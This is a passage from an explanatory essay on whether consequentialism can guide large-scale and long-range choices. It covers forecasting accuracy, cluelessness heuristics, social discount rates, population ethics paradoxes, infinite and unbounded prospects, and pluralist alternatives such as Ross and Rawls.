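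Tetlock's main study, published in 2005, found that specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on matters such as changes of leader. Accuracy fell as the events became more distant. But the study did not find that experts were no better than chance, and it had no data on forecasts beyond a few years. Data on long-range forecasts are scarce because, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out, a proper experiment takes at least ten years to produce each result.

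In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored some forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of 21 states or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Over 25 years, 12% of the possible nuclear declarations and 23% of the possible border changes and secessions occurred.

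*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, scores the forecasts by the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfectly separating the two kinds of event scores 1.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
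| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, specialists and others | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Nuclear specialists forecast almost as accurately 25 years ahead as 5. On average, they gave Pakistan and North Korea, which both went on to test weapons, a 71% and 72% chance of becoming nuclear powers, while non-specialists gave them about 50%. Expertise didn't help in forecasting border changes, where errors grew two and a half times as fast. Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that nuclear programmes follow regular causes, while borders change for too many different reasons to predict well. He thinks some things may even be easier to predict in the long run, such as the effect of economic development on democracy.

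Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into these scores. The groups were small, with only four nuclear specialists in 1988. The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was fairly calm. A different history could have reversed some results. In 1997, for example, the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, against 18% for the others, and scored better because no war came.

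Twenty-five years is also short compared with the periods that Lenman and Mogensen have in mind, and small errors build up over longer periods. A constant risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance over a century, but a risk of 0.5% gives only 39%. The forecasters were also predicting events, not the difference that a choice would make to them. Paul Poast, another commentator, points out that a government wants to know how far sanctions would change the chance of an Iranian bomb. A donor likewise needs to know how the future with her bed nets differs from the future without them, and nobody can observe that difference.

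### Rules for the clueless

Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, offer a way to decide despite ignorance of the long-run consequences. They want to avoid both being paralysed by that ignorance and spending far too much effort on ordinary decisions. They distinguish *substantive* rationality, which is choosing the option that our reasons support, from *procedural* rationality, which is deciding in a sensible way. A donor who compares published estimates and ignores the year 3000 may be procedurally rational, even if nobody can say whether she chose the best charity. Bales's distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure allows consequentialists to make the same move.

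Gesang (2020), in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, thinks that even Hare's critical level needs heuristics, because Hare never explained how to calculate there. His example is an unnecessary car trip. One proposal for estimating its harm is

harm of the trip = (emissions from the trip ÷ all emissions) × total harm from climate change

Gesang considers the last figure unknowable, and cites an attempt to estimate it that failed to anticipate the rise of China. The formula also only gives each driver a share of the harm, without showing that any single trip makes a difference. Gesang recommends focusing on actions that might achieve something comparatively large, instead of symbolic contributions to collective projects. This advice helps someone deciding between cancelling a drive and campaigning for a new railway. It helps less with bed nets, whose distant effects could be large, and either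 good or bad.

Thorstad extends the heuristic approach to organisations in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*. A shopper can sensibly buy the first apple that is ripe, unblemished and cheap enough, but a company shouldn't buy an orchard that way. Organisations usually have more at stake than individuals, and more expertise. They also have to decide collectively and can't rely on evolved instincts. The rules researchers have found in business tend to suit one firm. Cisco, for example, would buy only companies with at most 75 employees, at least 75% of them engineers.

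Thorstad therefore looks to methods planners have developed for "deep uncertainty", where they can't agree on probabilities or even on the possible outcomes. The Thames Estuary 2100 project drew on these methods to plan London's flood defences for the rest of the century. If the walls were too low, parts of the city would flood, and if they were too high, the government would waste billions. Because climate models couldn't reliably predict local conditions so far ahead, the planners prepared several sequences of works and decided which changes, such as a certain rise in sea level, should prompt a switch from one to another.

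This is a good answer to uncertainty about the Thames, because officials can measure the water every year and everyone agrees that London should stay dry. But officials can't measure how bed nets will affect the far future, and people don't agree on which effects would be good.

### Does local success carry over?

The Effective Altruism Forum post *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* grants that following common-sense morality may often have unexpectedly good results, but asks why a rule's success at a local scale should be evidence of its success over the far future. Gigerenzer's defence of simple rules doesn't answer this. Simple rules predict well because they don't read too much into limited data, but our picture of the world may leave out whatever matters most. We also can't check a rule for choosing charities against its effects in the year 3000, as the clothing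 retailer could check its nine-month rule against what customers did.

Defenders reply that people often do well to trust instincts whose origin they don't understand. Someone a thousand years ago had good reason to avoid food that disgusted her, though she knew nothing about evolution. The instinct to be honest may be similar, since honesty helps people co-operate, and a more co-operative humanity should have a better future. Critics can answer that these instincts evolved because they helped individuals and small groups survive, and that nothing has tested their effects over the very long run.

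Another reply is that people have always had to make unprecedented choices, such as whether to emigrate to America in the 1700s, and some had better reasons for their choice than others. But the emigrants mostly wanted a better life for themselves and their children, and they or their children could see how it turned out.

A rule that is only slightly better than chance is worth following, but we can't learn from experience whether a rule meets that standard for long-run consequences. It might pick the better option 51% of the time, or it might do so 49% of the time and be worth reversing. This counts against Thorstad and Mogensen's claim that heuristics produce effective decisions, if "effective" includes effects on the far future. It doesn't show that a donor who uses a heuristic is irrational, since the critic has no better method to offer her.

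### The medic again

All these difficulties also arise in everyday choices. Greaves's examples include which job to take, whether to have children and whether to give up caffeine. Even the medic at the rockfall changes who will be born for the rest of history by treating Ben, Carla and Dev instead of Ana. If distant effects count, then strictly speaking no choice is local, because none affects only a few people in the near future.

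A critic who trusts consequences only in local choices could reply that the distant effects of the medic's choice cancel out, because she has no particular reason to think that Ana's descendants will do more good than Ben's. Governments, by contrast, often adopt energy or population policies because they expect lasting effects. This difference is real, but it doesn't match the difference between small and large choices. Buying one bed net for a few dollars involves complex cluelessness, while changing which side of the road a whole country drives on may involve simple cluelessness.

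Greaves observes that most people accept some arbitrariness in everyday decisions, and that we would think someone unwell if she could not act whenever the arguments were inconclusive. So either the donor's discomfort is also excessive, or Greaves has not yet identified its cause.

Our ignorance of long-run consequences is not enough to support Lenman's conclusion that consequentialism is false. *The Cluelessness Objection* describes a woman who must pull a magic lever left or right, knowing that the fate of the world depends on it but not which way is safe. It would be odd to conclude that the fate of the world doesn't matter. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, similarly argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a real world outside their minds.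 A critic who wants a theory to tell people what to do will find this unsatisfying, because the woman must still pull the lever without knowing which way is safe.

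## Can outcomes be ranked when populations are huge and futures are long?

Even someone who knew every consequence of two options might find it hard to choose between them. One future could have more people and the other happier people, or one could be better for the next century and the other for the millennium after that. Choosing by outcomes requires a way to rank futures as well as a way to predict them, and some critics of consequentialism doubt that any acceptable ranking exists.

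### What a benefit a century away is worth

Economists usually count a later benefit for less than an equal one today. At a discount rate of r a year, £1 in t years is worth e^(−rt) pounds now. Many economists calculate the rate with a formula that Frank Ramsey's work on saving inspired:

r = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, η (eta) measures how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer, and δ (delta) is the rate at which we discount well-being itself merely because it comes later. Only δ gives less weight to future people's well-being. The other term, ηg, accounts for their probably being richer. If they were going to be poorer, g would be negative and ηg would lower the discount rate.

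The economist Nicholas Stern reviewed climate change for the British government in 2006 and recommended large, early cuts in emissions. The American economist William Nordhaus replied in 2007 with a much more gradual plan. Most of the disagreement comes from these numbers:

| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of £1 million in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | £247,000 |
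| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | £4,100 |

The values differ by a factor of about sixty. That somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Nordhaus's 5.5% discount rate is an average for the first half-century, and growth in his model slows after that, which lowers the rate. At a constant 5%, Stern's value would still be 37 times Nordhaus's.

Stern gave future people nearly the same importance as present ones. His δ of 0.1% allows only for the chance that humanity will not survive to enjoy the benefits. Nordhaus chose δ and η together so that r would match actual returns on investments. But the difference in δ accounts for a factor of only about 4. The remaining factor of 15 comes from η and g, so two people who agree that every generation matters equally could still disagree by that much.

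The choice of η is a choice of utility scale. Economists usually assume that

u(c) = c^(1 − η) ÷ (1 − η)

where c is consumption. If η is 1, u is the logarithm, and every doubling of consumption adds the same well-being. If η is 2, going from £20,000 to £40,000 adds only half as much as going from £10,000 to £20,000. As with the traveller's two scales, the order of the outcomes can't show which is correct.

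Researchers have tried to estimate η from behaviour. Insurance purchases suggest a figure between 2 and 4. British tax rates implied about 2 in 1973 and about 1.3 or 1.4 in the late 1990s, assuming the government wanted every taxpayer to give up the same amount of well-being. These figures measure attitudes to risk and to inequality between people alive now, while the Ramsey formula uses η for inequality between generations. Someone who uses the same number for all of them, and sets η at 2 because our descendants will be richer than us, must also accept that a pound is worth 100 times as much to a person with a tenth of our income. An η of 2 is therefore a reason to spend less on our descendants and far more on poor people abroad, a conclusion they may not want.

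Drupp et al. (2015) note that economists' debates about discounting have mostly focused on the parts of the Ramsey formula and the ethics behind them. They surveyed about 200 experts, and more than nine in ten accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's rate is inside that range, while Nordhaus's is well outside it.

The British government has since revisited every number in the formula. Its old rate of 3.5% combined 0.5% for δ, 2% for ηg and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) kept δ at 0.5% but recommended a growth rate of 1.5% and an η of 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5% because a safe benefit is especially valuable if disaster makes people poor. The result is 0.5 + 1.25 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.875%. After comparing this with bond yields, foreign guidelines and a survey, they rounded it up to 2% and added 1% for the risk in ordinary projects.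 The University of York (2026) reported in November that the Treasury had cut its headline rate to 3% and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full.

Freeman and Groom also proposed lower rates for later years: 2.5% after year 30 and 2.25% after year 75. On their schedule, £1 million in a century is worth about £78,000 today. For projects whose benefits are greatest in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, they recommended rates of 1.5%, 1% and 0.75% over the same periods, which make the same sum worth about £339,000. Beyond 125 years, and for the largest projects, they advise analysts to weigh consequences more fully by estimating well-being directly instead of relying on a standard rate. A discount rate, like a welfare weight, is a local rule because it values a small change to a future that we otherwise take for granted.

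Setting δ at or near zero is the most popular repair among philosophers. It is hard to see why curing a headache should matter less in one year than in another. A positive δ can also favour outcomes that are better for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live in this century with a well-being of 80 or in the next with 82, with no effect on anyone else. At a δ of 0.5% a year, well-being a century away counts for 61% as much, so her later life scores 50 and the earlier one ranks higher.

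If δ is zero, the present generation may have to make enormous sacrifices. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, on plausible assumptions, it would have to save more than two-thirds of its income. A higher η reduces the sacrifice without treating anyone as less important, because it makes a pound worth less to rich descendants. But if we choose η to get a tolerable answer, we are using our judgement about how much to save to set the utility scale, whereas a utilitarian hoped to use the utility scale to decide how much to save.

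Rejecting consequentialism does not remove this problem. A government that thinks it owes its successors a fair inheritance, regardless of total well-being, still has to decide how much to spend on sea walls. But it can decide case by case, while a consequentialist needs to know how much a benefit at any one date counts relative to the same benefit at any other.

### How many people there should be

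The Ramsey formula takes the size of each generation as given, but many policies change it. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked how we should compare futures that contain different people. In his examples, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, one woman can undergo treatment that will give the child she is carrying a better life. Another can have a child with a better life only by postponing her pregnancy, and it would be a different child. Parfit thought that both women should act, and that it makes no difference that the second would have a different child. One simple explanation is the total utilitarian view that the best outcome contains the greatest total of whatever makes life worth living.

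If outcomes are ranked by total well-being, adding enough people can outweigh any loss of quality, as long as the lives remain worth living. Suppose 10 billion people each have a well-being of 100, for a total of 1 trillion, and a life barely worth living has a well-being of 0.01. A population of 101 trillion such lives has a total of 1.01 trillion, so it is better. In general, if N people have a well-being of h, a population at any lower positive level ε is better if it has more than N × h ÷ ε members. Parfit called this the *repugnant conclusion*.

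Judging populations by their average well-being avoids the repugnant conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, happy one. But it has results at least as strange. If everyone alive were in agony, adding people in slightly less agony would raise the average, which would count as an improvement. Another option is to subtract a *critical level*, such as 20, from each person's well-being before adding up the total. Adding 1,000 people at 10 then scores −10,000, while adding 50 people at −100 scores −6,000. It would therefore be better to create the 50 people with terrible lives than the 1,000 people with lives worth living.

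A series of steps leads to the repugnant conclusion even without adding up totals:

1. Start with 10 billion people at 100. Add 10 billion more at 50, which harms nobody and creates lives well worth living. This seems no worse.
2. Now move all 20 billion to 80. Average well-being rises from 75 to 80 and inequality disappears, so this seems better.
3. A population of 20 billion at 80 is therefore better than 10 billion at 100. Repeat the steps, and each round doubles the population and lowers well-being by a fifth. After 21 rounds, everyone is below 1.

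Broome, in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that some step-by-step arguments of this kind are invalid because a series can keep falling without reaching the bottom. If well-being fell from 100 to 75, then 62.5, then 56.25, with each fall half the last, it would never go below 50. So someone may accept that a much larger population with *slightly* lower well-being is always better, and still deny that a population with lives barely worth living could ever be better than the first. The three steps above avoid this fallacy because each round reduces well-being by the same fraction. An opponent has to reject one of the steps at some level of well-being and explain why it was acceptable just above that level.

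### Arrhenius's theorem and the 2021 statement

The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that the difficulty isn't limited to the theories above. One of his strongest theorems, from 2011, is about five conditions:

- *Egalitarian dominance*: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one has the same well-being, which is higher than anyone's in the other, the equal one is better.
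- *Non-extreme priority*: a slight gain for one person can't outweigh a fall from excellent lives to barely good ones for a large enough number of others.
- *Non-elitism*: a slight loss for one better-off person can be worth accepting if it lifts enough worse-off people to nearly the same level.
- *Weak non-sadism*: for some number of bad lives, adding them is never better than adding lives worth living, however many.
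- *Weak quality addition*: for some group of excellent lives, adding it is at least as good as adding a certain number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

No ranking of populations meets all five conditions if "at least as good as" is transitive and a finite number of slight steps leads from an excellent life to a terrible one. Total utilitarianism fails the last of the five. With the earlier numbers, it ranks a population of 1 billion lives at −100 and 111 trillion at 0.01 above a population of 10 billion lives at 100, because the first has a total of 1.01 trillion and the second has a total of 1 trillion.

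One worry is that no moral theory can be justified, since a justified theory must presumably be consistent. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) discusses this worry and a modest reply, which is that moral theories may all recommend the same climate policy, given the facts. The paradoxes of population ethics would then not matter to that decision.

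In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers agree that a theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that its other features may prove decisive. They also agree that we shouldn't doubt that ethics is coherent just because the conclusion follows from plausible principles. They neither endorse nor oppose the conclusion, total utilitarianism or any population policy.

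Their reasons differ. Some think the impossibility theorems are strong arguments for the repugnant conclusion. Others distrust the intuition against it, since people can't picture trillions of lives and may imagine a life barely worth living as a bad one. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) uses both kinds of argument. Some signatories doubt that "a life worth living" is clear enough for the question to have an answer, and some point out that such vast populations may never be possible.

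They also argue that theories that seem to avoid the conclusion have similar implications when we add people to an existing population. Suppose 1,000 people have already lived at −10. Adding ten people at 100 raises the average to −8.9, but adding 100,000 people at 0.1 raises it to 0, so even someone who judges by averages must prefer adding the 100,000. This is their most persuasive argument because it removes the main advantage of the rival theories. The statement shows that experts who accept the theorems need not treat them as a refutation of total utilitarianism. It doesn't show that the repugnant conclusion is true, and people who find it unbelievable can still count it against a theory that implies it.

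Accepting the repugnant conclusion is now probably the leading solution, though its drawback is obvious. The main alternative is to allow gaps in the ranking, and Arrhenius, in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, considers whether imprecision could solve the problem. One version uses every critical level from 0 to 20 and ranks one future above another only if it is better at all of them. The future with 101 trillion people is better at a critical level of 0 and much worse at 20, so we don't have to call it better overall. But this rule can also fail to identify real harm. Suppose a warmer climate reduces existing people's well-being by 10 billion units and also leads to an extra billion people with a well-being of 15 each. The net result is +5 billion at a critical level of 0 and −15 billion at 20, so we can no longer say that the warming makes things worse.

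Arrhenius's theorem applies to anyone who thinks some populations are better than others, including someone who also believes in rights and promises. A person can avoid it by refusing to rank populations and asking only whether an act wrongs somebody. But the woman who doesn't postpone her pregnancy wrongs nobody in the usual sense, since her child has a good life and would not otherwise have existed. So people who do this have trouble explaining why she should wait.

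### When one group outweighs everything else

Large numbers can dominate a utilitarian sum even when the population is fixed. Harsanyi's weighted sum implies that a benefit to a million similar people is a million times as good as the same benefit to one of them. Small benefits to a big enough group therefore outweigh everything else. The group might be people who need a cheap bed net, animals on factory farms or everyone who will ever live. Oregon's first list was a small example, with 105 capped teeth worth as much as one life-saving operation.

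Future people are by far the largest group. On Bostrom's figures, a programme that saved 10,000 children a year would have to run for 1,000 years to do as much good as cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion. Giving each future life only a thousandth of the weight of a present one would not remove the problem. The same cut in risk would still be worth a full year of the programme, and a slightly larger cut would again easily outweigh it.

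Discounting future well-being would stop the future from dominating. At an annual rate of 1.5%, one life today counts as much as 1,800 lives in 500 years. But discounting gives up impartiality, and it doesn't stop large groups alive now, such as farm animals, from dominating. Some people instead use total well-being to decide where to donate, but not to govern the rest of their lives.

Anyone who thinks it is better to save more people feels some of this pressure, including most non-consequentialists. But non-consequentialists also recognise personal commitments and limits on sacrifice, so they don't have to give the large group everything they have. A consequentialist who thinks we may give less has to explain why the best outcome isn't what matters.

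### Futures that never end

If the future has no end, there may be no total to maximise. Suppose every generation has a well-being of 1 in one future and 2 in another. The second is plainly better, but both sums are infinite. Relieving a famine would add a finite amount to an infinite total and leave it unchanged. If good generations with a well-being of 1 alternate with bad ones at −1, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 for ever. Counting the same generations in a different order, with two good ones for each bad one, makes the total grow without limit.

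The natural repair is to compare running totals, counting one future as better than another if its total stays higher from some date onwards. This ranks the future of 2s above the future of 1s and makes famine relief worthwhile again. But the ranking now depends on the order in which things happen, which should not matter in an impartial theory.

If impartiality allows us to swap infinitely many people at once, it conflicts with the principle that a change is an improvement if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. An example is a street that runs forever in both directions, with one person in each numbered house. Everyone in houses 1 and above is happy, and everyone else is miserable. If the person in house 0 becomes happy too, that is better for one person and worse for nobody, so the street has improved. But the new street looks exactly like the old one moved along by one house,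 so if it doesn't matter *who* is happy, the two streets are equally good.

Discounting also gives endless futures a finite total, provided total well-being grows more slowly than the discount rate. At a δ of 0.1%, a well-being of 1 a year forever adds up to about 1,000. The economist Partha Dasgupta pointed out that the rate could be so small that it would never affect a practical decision. Even a rate that small violates strict impartiality, though by an amount nobody would notice. Others argue that humanity will certainly die out, so the sums are finite even without discounting.

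Like the population paradoxes, this problem also affects non-consequentialists. In the discussion of the online essay *Arguments for utilitarianism are impossibility arguments under unbounded prospects*, the essayist notes that conflicts about infinite populations trouble everyone with impartial intuitions. The essay itself is about a problem that remains even if the future is certain to be finite.

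### Prospects with no upper limit

The St Petersburg game is an old puzzle about gambling. Toss a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, the prize is 2, on the second it is 4, on the third it is 8, and so on. The expected prize is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, although every prize is finite. Total well-being could work the same way, because nobody can be certain of a maximum for the number of people who will ever live. Someone who maximises expected total well-being must prefer the game to any fixed amount of well-being.

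Giving the game infinite expected value conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom. Suppose future B is better than future A, and the game is better than both. By continuity, some lottery between A and the game is exactly as good as B. But a lottery with any chance of the game has infinite expected value, so it is better than B, and a lottery with no chance of the game is just A, which is worse than B. Harsanyi's theorem assumes continuity, so once we allow prospects like the game, its assumptions rule out the view that many people use it to support.

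The philosophers Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs describe how such a person can be led into a sure loss. She holds a ticket for one St Petersburg game, and a genie offers to tell her the result. Any result will be finite, so once she hears it she will pay 100 to swap it for a ticket to a new game. If she listens, she is certain to end up with a new ticket minus 100, which is worse than the ticket she began with. Knowing this, she would pay 50 to avoid hearing the result, although the information itself does no harm.

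Other arguments for utilitarianism that avoid Harsanyi's axioms have a similar problem. Zachary Goodsell proved in 2021 that no ranking of such prospects can satisfy impartiality together with two other principles:

- *Stochastic dominance*: if one prospect gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some, it is better.
- *Anteriority*: if every possible person has the same chances under two prospects, they are equally good.

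Russell later proved that impartiality and stochastic dominance also conflict with *separability*, the principle that we can ignore people whom our choice doesn't affect. Utilitarians have used versions of impartiality, anteriority and separability to argue for adding up well-being, so they can't drop the principles that create these conflicts without weakening those arguments.

The leading repair is to give value an upper limit, for example with

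V = 1 − e^(−T/K)

where T is total well-being and K is a large constant. V never exceeds 1, so no prospect has an infinite expected value. The limit also stops a vast future from outweighing everything. If we could be sure of a future with a total of 5K, which scores 0.993, we should not accept a 1% risk of ending up with nothing for the sake of a larger one, because the gamble could never score more than 0.99.

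The drawback is that the value of helping someone depends on how well everybody else is doing. When T is 10 times K, one more good life adds about 1/22,000 as much as it would if T were close to zero. So how much it matters to save a drowning child, compared with keeping a promise, could depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, or on a planet we will never visit. Most people who favor adding up well-being do so for reasons that are supposed to rule out this kind of dependence.

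Some of this trouble extends beyond utilitarianism. A selfish person who values each extra year of her own life equally, without limit, can lose to the same genie. But the essayist thinks these results are worse for utilitarians than the paradoxes about infinite populations are. Other people can rank outcomes impartially when nothing is uncertain and choose another way of dealing with risk, but a utilitarian who does that is no longer maximising expected total well-being. A person whose reasons include keeping promises and respecting rights can often decide without ranking these prospects, though she will have to rank them if she has met all her duties and still has money to give away.

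## Can consequentialism be only a heuristic, and do other theories do better?

Calling consequentialism only a heuristic may mean that weighing consequences is one part of morality, as it is for a person who meets her other duties and then gives away what is left. But "heuristic" can mean other things. We can't judge a heuristic without knowing its aim, so a critic who thinks that weighing consequences works for small choices but fails for large ones has to say what the aim is.

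### What is the heuristic for?

A critic may say that the aim is to bring about the best total consequences. This critic keeps consequentialism as the criterion of rightness and objects only to a decision procedure, much as Smart and Hare do. Biased forecasts and failed reforms are then evidence about which methods produce good outcomes. The position is coherent, but it accepts consequentialism as a moral theory.

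The philosopher W. D. Ross suggests a better answer for the critic. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repairing wrongs we have done, returning kindness, not harming people and doing good (beneficence). He called these duties *prima facie* because each one settles what we should do unless another outweighs it. He thought that no deeper principle unites them and that there is no formula for weighing them. On this view, weighing consequences is a good method for fulfilling the duty of beneficence. It gives the right answer overall when no other duty is at stake, or when the others support the same act.

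This explains the rockfall case well. The medic has promised nothing to any of the four patients and does not injure the ones she leaves, so her choice depends on beneficence. If she had promised Ana's mother to treat Ana first, counting lives would no longer be enough to decide whom to treat.

Ross's view explains less well why scale should matter. Large-scale choices often involve several duties, since new laws usually affect contracts, property and people who stand to lose. But a son deciding whether to sell a house he promised his father he would keep also has several duties to weigh, while a foundation choosing between two vaccines for a million strangers may have only beneficence to consider. If Ross is right, weighing consequences goes wrong where other duties are at stake, and those are not always the choices that affect the most people.

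A pluralist like Ross also faces many of the puzzles about huge populations and tiny probabilities. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *Puzzles for Everyone* that any complete moral theory needs an account of beneficence and of risk. He quotes Rawls, who thought a doctrine that ignored consequences would be "irrational, crazy".

### The train to crazy town

A critic may reply that morality has no complete theory, and that we should use utilitarian reasoning as long as its verdicts seem sound. A reader of the post *When to get off the train to crazy town* describes doing this. He had concluded that the best possible future was one in which an AI filled the universe with tiny minds in constant bliss, and that he should devote his life to making it more likely. He kept putting off acting on this, and eventually noticed that the prospect made him sad. He decided that utilitarianism was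 "a map not the territory", which approximated his values well in most situations but badly in this one.

The train image comes from an interview with Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the funder Open Philanthropy, published as *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). Each stop is a stranger conclusion than the last, and the philosopher driving the train wants the passengers to give up all their other goals for that conclusion. Some passengers get off before the stop where only the risk of human extinction matters, while others stay on, and there may be more stops after that.

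The economist Tyler Cowen raised a similar idea with the philosopher William MacAskill in 2022, in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, asking whether utilitarian calculation is "only a mid-scale theory". He thought it suited questions such as whether rent control works or tariffs are good, but not infinite futures, or how one person should live, because people are necessarily partial. So Cowen agrees with Goodin about private life and with the critic about the far future. He also offered to bet 1,000 to 1 that MacAskill would fight for the humans in a war with aliens, though MacAskill had called it a toss-up which civilisation would be better. MacAskill replied that he also gives some weight to a more partial view.

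Cowen argued in a 1996 article that it is hard to give well-being weight without letting it outweigh everything else. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except well-being, because it keeps promises and respects rights, and this advantage counts for 100. Now keep adding people who each gain a little from B. If each gain counts for 0.001, B overtakes A after 100,000 people. Preventing this requires later gains to count for less and less. If the first million count for 40 in total, the next million for 20, the next for 10 and so on, the sum never reaches 80, so A stays better however many people are added. But a gain to someone in the tenth million then counts for 1/512 as much as the same gain to someone in the first. Anyone who rejects both results has to say that, beyond some point, A and B can't be compared.

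That point need not be exact. A driver can be right to stop before she falls asleep without knowing which mile is the last safe one. But her reason to stop gets stronger the further she goes, and a passenger on Cotra's train needs a reason like that too. Ignorance is sometimes such a reason. In Conversations with Tyler, MacAskill refuses to plan around the possibility that economic growth will continue for 100 trillion years, because it seems so unlikely to him. But ignorance gives no reason to get off at the repugnant conclusion, because in Parfit's example we know exactly how well off everyone is. Someone who gets off there is relying on her reaction to the conclusion, and that reaction doesn't show which step of the argument was wrong.

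### Why not just refuse to go on?

Some people don't think they need to find the wrong step. The blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing a book by MacAskill, wrote that if every set of axioms had terrible implications when extended to infinity, he would refuse to extend any of them that far. This is tempting for anyone who thinks there are no objective moral truths, since nothing then seems to make their answer mistaken. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also treats ethics as deciding what to do rather than discovering facts, but he thinks people who see it this way still have reason to seek consistency.

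He uses three claims that many people find plausible:

- It is wrong to let a child drown in front of you to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

Nobody can follow all three, even someone who doesn't care much about consistency, just as nobody can both buy the suit and not buy it. Carlsmith says such a policy is "not a thing". This argument doesn't depend on moral truth or on a taste for tidy systems.

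A circle of preferences is different, because a person can have one. She may approve of each step towards the repugnant conclusion and still prefer the population she started with. Carlsmith doubts that the usual objection, that she will lose money by trading in a circle, is enough. She can plan ahead to avoid the losses, they are probably small in real life, and breaking the circle means giving up a preference she really has.

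He finds more trouble in how a circle affects other choices. Suppose she prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. A coin toss will decide which fruit she gets, and she can choose between two bets:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Apples | Pears |
| Bet 2 | Oranges | Grapes |
| Bet 2 with the fruit swapped | Grapes | Oranges |

Bet 1 is better than Bet 2 whichever way the coin lands. But swapping the fruit in Bet 2 makes it better than Bet 1 whichever way the coin lands, without changing any of the chances. If only the chances matter, she should choose each bet over the other. She can reply that something besides the chances matters, but she will then need new exceptions elsewhere.

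In a second essay, Carlsmith gives a more positive reason to work through such conflicts, which is that doing so helps people see what they are doing. A man who owns slaves may write that all men are equal. Noticing the conflict doesn't force him to free anyone, but he can no longer believe that he treats all men equally. Similarly, someone who laughs at utilitarians for accepting the repugnant conclusion may think her own view has no ugly implications, when no such view is possible. Carlsmith likes the looser, pluralist outlook that many former utilitarians adopt, but he thinks it has a drawback. A total utilitarian knows what she is working for, while a person who relies on common sense may not know where it came from and so be unable to tell whether she would endorse it.

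Checking a moral theory against one's feelings can also mislead. The same check would have reassured the many slaveholders who felt no discomfort about slavery.

Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* limits what someone who denies that there are moral truths has to accept. It examines the practice of overruling ordinary judgements for the sake of a simpler and deeper theory. If there are moral truths, simplicity can be evidence for a theory. For example, suppose that each of ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, is either wrong or permissible. If ten unrelated principles govern them, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. If a single feature explains them all, and there are 20 candidates for it, only 20 patterns are possible. When the pattern we observe is one of those 20, it was about 50 times as likely on the simple theory. That may justify overruling a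 judgement or two that doesn't fit.

Without moral truths, this argument fails, and Zhao doubts that another can replace it. Convenience is a poor reason to prefer a simple theory, since people make most everyday moral judgements without effort, while a utilitarian may have to do long calculations. A taste for simplicity is also a poor reason, because it would be self-assertive to condemn other people based on a taste they don't share. So a critic who denies moral truth can keep an untidy set of judgements if it is consistent. A critic who believes in moral truth can also keep an untidy set if she trusts ordinary judgements as much as Ross did. He compared the basic duties to mathematical axioms and wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic".

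### Primary goods and individual complaints

Some critics do offer a complete alternative, at least for part of morality. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls compares people's shares of *primary goods* instead of their utilities. Primary goods are things that anyone would want whatever their aims, including liberties, opportunities, income, positions of authority and the social conditions for self-respect. He puts basic liberties first, and allows inequalities in income and authority only if they benefit the least advantaged group.

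To identify that group, we need an index that combines different goods. Suppose factory workers earn £20,000 and score 2 out of 10 for authority at work, while small farmers earn £16,000 and score 6. If a point of authority is worth £500, the workers' total is £21,000 and the farmers' is £19,000, so the farmers are worse off. If it is worth £2,000, the totals are £24,000 and £28,000, and the workers are worse off. Arrow pointed out in 1973 that choosing such weights is in principle as hard as comparing utilities. He also asked whether a haemophiliac who needs thousands of dollars of treatment a year is as well off as a healthy person with the same income.

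Rawls replied that he needs an index only for the least advantaged, and that we can ask which combination of goods a typical member of that group would rationally prefer. He accepted that this relies on intuition. His method has a practical advantage, since officials can observe incomes and legal rights more easily than happiness. But choosing his weights requires the same kind of judgement as choosing welfare weights.

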